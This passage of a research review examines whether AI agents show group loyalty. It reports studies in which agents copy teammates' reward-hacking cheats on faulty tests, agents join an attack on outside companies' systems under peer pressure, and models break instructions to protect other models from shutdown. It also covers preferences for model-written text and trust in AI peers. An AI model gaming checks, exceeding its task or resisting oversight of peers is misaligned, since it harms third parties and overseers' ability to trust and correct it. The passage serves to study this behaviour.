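Pressure also played a part. One agent had decided that it shouldn't harm systems outside its task, but went ahead after another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline. But pressure can't explain every sacrifice, because several agents tried risky experiments before the coordinator appointed anyone to recruit volunteers.

Together, these explanations account for most of what the agents did. Attachment to the group could also have contributed, but the transcripts contain no comparison that would isolate its effect. The words "swarm" and "collective" don't settle the question, since they also accurately describe a thousand agents working together.

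### How cheating passes between teammates

Agents also followed the example of others. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The transcripts can't show whether it would have stopped if its peers had. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this kind of influence in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna.

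Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any problem they couldn't complete. In the team versions, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, which usually showed whether an automated check had accepted each submission.

Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A separate experiment varied the number of cheaters in the record.

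| Accepted cheaters in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Luna's high cheating rate without any example probably comes from a sentence explaining that the check accepts work that passes the visible tests. That sentence by itself led 44% of lone agents to cheat.

Vaid argues that agents learn a group norm from the record, which shows what teammates do and what the system tolerates. The labels did matter, since adding to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But most of the effect didn't require a teammate. When the same cheat was presented as the agent's own earlier attempt, 86% copied it, compared with 100% when it came from a teammate. A message in which the cheater endorsed its method made no difference. The example also showed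 agents a working method, which helps explain why 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw.

Honest teammates could slow the spread of cheating. When the record didn't label the cheat, one warning in the team chat cut cheating from 64% to 21%. But once the check had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabeled work of six neighbors and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. In another experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The habit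 therefore depended mainly on the conversation in the prompt, and little of it passed to a successor.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. It had also barely followed its group's favoritism in Chen's scripted histories. This may not hold for Claude models in general, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

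All these examples came from the agent's own team or had no named source. The experiments show that agents follow a teammate's example, but they didn't test whether agents would ignore the same example from a rival team. Soffer and colleagues' results on wrong answers suggest that a team label could affect whether agents follow an example.

### Was there an out-group?

The agents on the message board had no rival group, and any agent that found the board could read and post. Signatures showed only that two messages came from the same author, so they didn't mark who belonged to the collective. Agents sometimes helped new arrivals by warning them that looking at the answer might spoil their score.

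Agents quarreled, usually over specific conduct. One complained that another had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking its work. Other agents refused to take part in the attack because they considered it unethical, and OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe the collective punishing these agents, which would have been evidence that it distinguished members from outsiders. The companies that the agents attacked were also outsiders, but the reasons for joining concern access and information, not hostility.

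The closest thing to smaller groups was teams of agents that had the same task and called one another "exact duplicates". They had a practical reason to work together, since a solution for one would work for the others. Wijk and colleagues didn't test whether an agent would favor a duplicate over another agent when the task was irrelevant.

GPT-5.6 Sol agents, about 5% of those in the attack, used the same board as the research model and built on its discoveries. This shows that agents could cooperate across models, but both models came from OpenAI, and agents' names usually referred to tasks rather than models. In Del Giudice and colleagues' experiments, mixed teams split into factions only when the prompts showed labels. The agents on the board may have cooperated partly because nothing drew their attention to the difference between models.

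## Whether agents side with AI against humans

Agents on the message board shared a developer, and most shared a model. The much broader label "AI" covers every agent and makes people the out-group. An agent could side with AI by preferring text that reads like a model's, by trusting an answer because an AI gave it, or by giving more to AIs than to people. Each of these behaviors needs its own evidence. For example, a shopping assistant that prefers the way models write might still treat people and AIs alike when told which is which.

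### Choosing between human and model text

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models favor items that a model has described. They collected human-written ads for 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote their own versions. The models then read one human text and one model text about an item and chose which to recommend. The prompt didn't say who had written either text.

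The researchers tried to give the human and AI texts the same facts. For products, GPT-4 reduced the human ad to a list of features, and the writing model worked from that list. For papers, the researchers gave the writing model everything except the abstract and aimed for a similar length. The film summaries were less closely matched, because the models received only a title and a year and had to draw the rest from their training data.

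Models might prefer text written by models because it is better. To check this, 13 research assistants, six for each type of item, made similar choices without knowing which texts a model had written. The table shows how often people and models chose the model's text.

| Item | GPT-4's text, people | GPT-4's text, models | GPT-3.5's text, people | GPT-3.5's text, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
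| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

People mostly preferred the ads written by humans, while models strongly preferred those written by GPT-4. The gap was smaller for papers and films, and it disappeared for GPT-3.5's film summaries. Only six people judged each type of item, so one or two with unusual tastes could have changed the human figures considerably.

The models' preference for model-written text may be stronger than the table suggests, because some models tended to pick whichever text came first. Suppose a model picks the first text on 80% of trials regardless of content, and picks the model-written text on 90% of the remaining trials. Each pair appears in both orders, so the model-written text comes first in half of the 80%, which gives it 40 percentage points. The remaining trials add 18, for a total of 58%, even though the model picks the model-written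 text 90% of the time when content determines its choice.

Laurito and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which model-written prose leads a model to favor whatever it describes. They also leave open the possibility that models react to signs of a human writer's social background, which model-written prose lacks. In that case, the bias would come partly from familiar prejudices against certain people rather than from solidarity with AI.

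### Self-recognition or a familiar style

Another possible explanation is that models recognize their own writing. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues linked models' preference for their own summaries to their ability to recognize them. If recognition explained the choices in Laurito and colleagues' experiment, a model should like its own text more than other models do. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, checked this with the same data, since each model had judged its own text and that of the other four:

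*own-model premium = average share of choices won by model text when its author is judging − average share when another model is judging*

For products, model judges chose model text over human text 78.8% of the time when they had written the model text themselves and 77.5% when another model had written it, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. The difference was −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 for films. Across all three it was 1.9 points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), which is not statistically significant. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a difference of five points, so a small difference is possible but a large one is unlikely.

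GPT-4's product ads, by contrast, won between 77% and 95% of the time, whichever model was judging. Żatuchin concludes that the models share a preference for model-written text. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the counts behind the analysis are public. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

A shared taste could come from familiarity. Żatuchin cites work by Koki Wataoka and colleagues in which models gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, regardless of who wrote it. Models trained on similar data may find one another's text predictable without identifying its author as an AI.

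More recent work finds that models do recognize their own text, at least implicitly. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models answer the same 20 prompts, then read their own and one another's answers. They measured the entropy of each model's next-word predictions, which is 0 when one word has all the probability and about 0.69 when two words are equally likely. Every model's entropy was lower on its own answers than on any other model's. In a comparison across sizes, the difference was 0.1 to 0.4 for models with about 70 billion parameters and almost zero for models with about 2 billion.

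G. and Lindsey trace part of this effect to an internal signal that tracks how surprising the latest word was. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so some of what looks like self-recognition is familiarity. Models could also report whether someone else had written the beginning of their reply, using a different mechanism. Both abilities distinguish a model from other models as well as from people, and neither amounts to a preference, so they are a poor basis for solidarity among AIs in general.

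Other studies have reached different conclusions about whether models favor their own work. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models screening job applicants may systematically prefer résumés they generated themselves, according to the University of Maryland (2026). But Żatuchin cites a 2026 study in which 20 models judged pairs of equally good answers, and eight favored their own answers while nine favored the other model's. A hiring model that prefers its own writing would also disadvantage applicants who used a rival model, so its in-group would be narrower than AI as a whole.

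A label can affect a model's judgment even when writing style does not. Żatuchin also cites work by Chae and colleagues in which merely labeling an answer as the judge's own changed its score. Researchers could run a similar test for bias toward AI in general by showing models the same ad twice, once attributed to a person and once to an AI.

### Trusting AI and human peers

In one version of their conformity experiment, Soffer and colleagues told each model that it was an AI assistant in a study with other AI assistants and some human participants. The seven peers who gave the wrong answer were labeled either all as AI assistants or all as human participants.

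| Wrong majority | Wrong answers adopted | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| No labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Human participants | 11.8% | 7.4% |

Without reasoning, models followed AI majorities 5.6 percentage points more often than human majorities (95% interval 3.4 to 7.8). This is less than half the gap between how often they followed Blue and Green majorities. The larger effect of an arbitrary color suggests that models don't have a strong attachment to AI as a group.

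About three quarters of the gap between AI and human majorities came from extra trust in AIs. Models distrusted the other color, but they did not follow human majorities significantly less than unlabeled ones. Soffer and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training models to take human input seriously may protect people from the usual distrust of outsiders. Or models may treat unlabeled participants in a study as human, in which case the "human" label adds no information and the unlabeled condition isn't a neutral baseline.

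Unlike a color, the label "AI" is also evidence of a source's likely abilities. Most of the questions tested knowledge or logic, and a model might reasonably rate an AI assistant as more likely than an unknown person to answer them correctly. That difference in expected accuracy alone could produce the gap. Questions that people answer better than AIs would help separate the effect of expected accuracy from that of group loyalty.

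A correct human did not help models resist a wrong AI majority. When one human gave the right answer and six AIs gave the same wrong one, models adopted the wrong answer 20.0% of the time, up from 17.4% when all seven peers were AIs. Something similar could happen when a human reviewer objects to a software change that several AI reviewers have approved, and another agent must decide whom to believe.

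Reasoning removed most of these effects. The gap between AI and human majorities fell to 0.8 points and was no longer significant. A correct human now slightly lowered conformity to the AI majority, from 8.1% to 6.9%.

### Dividing points with humans

Wang and colleagues repeated their minimal-group allocation experiment with one change. They told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. As before, column 7 treats both recipients equally, and lower columns favor the agent's own group when one recipient is from each group.

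| Outsider's loss per point gained | Mixed pairs, other group agents | Mixed pairs, other group human | Same-group pairs, other group human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.67 | 6.73 | 6.70 and 6.86 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 6.72 | 6.91 and 6.91 |
| ½ | 2.84 | 6.95 | 7.05 and 6.94 |

When the out-group was human, the bias disappeared in all three matrices. The agents' choices for mixed pairs did not differ significantly from their choices for two recipients in the same group. The agents divided the points about evenly and did not favor the humans either.

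This is good evidence that the word "human" changes how GPT-4o mini treats an out-group, but weaker evidence about whether agents treat AI and humans as separate groups. The agents were playing boarding-school pupils and their profiles did not mention AI, so they had little reason to see other humans as outsiders. A more direct test would tell an agent that it is an AI and ask it to divide ten points between another AI and a person, with and without the option to keep some for itself.

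### Protecting other models

Some models protect other AIs even when this conflicts with their assigned task. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) put eight models in situations where another model faced shutdown. All eight sometimes broke their instructions in order to protect it, although nobody had asked them to. They did so even when the other model had not been cooperative in the past, but more often when it had.

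The researchers, as quoted by Fortune (2026), suggest that models may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or perhaps "something resembling AI solidarity". A model with a general aversion to harm should protect a human colleague too, while a model acting out of solidarity with AI should protect the human less than it would another AI.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication on LessWrong, compared how much models protected an AI that might be shut down and a human employee who might be fired, and found no significant difference. It also confirmed that models protect their peers and that a good working relationship increases this protection. A small difference could have gone undetected, and losing a job is not the same as being shut down. Still, the result is better explained by a general reluctance to harm colleagues than by loyalty to AI. The role of past cooperation also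 fits Chen's finding that most models reward individuals who have been generous, whichever team they belong to.

### A hidden bias or none at all

Agents that treat people fairly may have no bias against them, or training may be suppressing one. Wang and colleagues argue for the second view. They think models learn a general bias against out-groups from human text, and that a separate norm suppresses it when the other party is human. In their experiments, the bias could return when agents doubted that the other group was human.

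That result suggests that the restraint depends on the agent believing the other group is human. It doesn't show a hidden bias against people, because an agent that no longer believes this is in much the same position as the agents in the original experiment, which favored their own group over other agents. Training may therefore be restraining an ordinary preference for the agent's own group rather than any particular hostility toward humans.

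Other evidence supports this more limited kind of masking. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that further training can reduce bias in what models write. Yet the models in Soffer and colleagues' experiment had gone through such training and still distrusted the other color. If these models generally distrust outsiders, training to respect human input is a plausible explanation for why they didn't clearly distrust humans.

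But deference doesn't fully explain the results. A model that had simply learned to agree with people should follow a human majority more than an AI one, and these models followed the AI majority more. Soffer and colleagues also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic publish guidance on which agents' instructions a model should follow, but not on how much weight to give another agent's answer. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the models trust AI peers more because of their training or despite it.

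The masking explanation also risks becoming impossible to disprove if fair treatment counts as a mask and unfair treatment as the mask slipping. Comparing versions of one model from different stages of training would make it testable. G. and Lindsey compared the publicly released training versions of OLMo-3. The base model was no more certain when reading its own text than when reading other models' text, and became so only after the first stage of training as an assistant.

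Researchers could test the same versions on Soffer and colleagues' questions with AI and human peers. If an early version favored AI peers and later training reduced this, that training would be suppressing a bias. But a base model has not yet learned to speak as an AI, so it has no obvious reason to treat AIs as its own group. If the preference for AI peers appeared only after the model learned to be an assistant, training would have created the bias.
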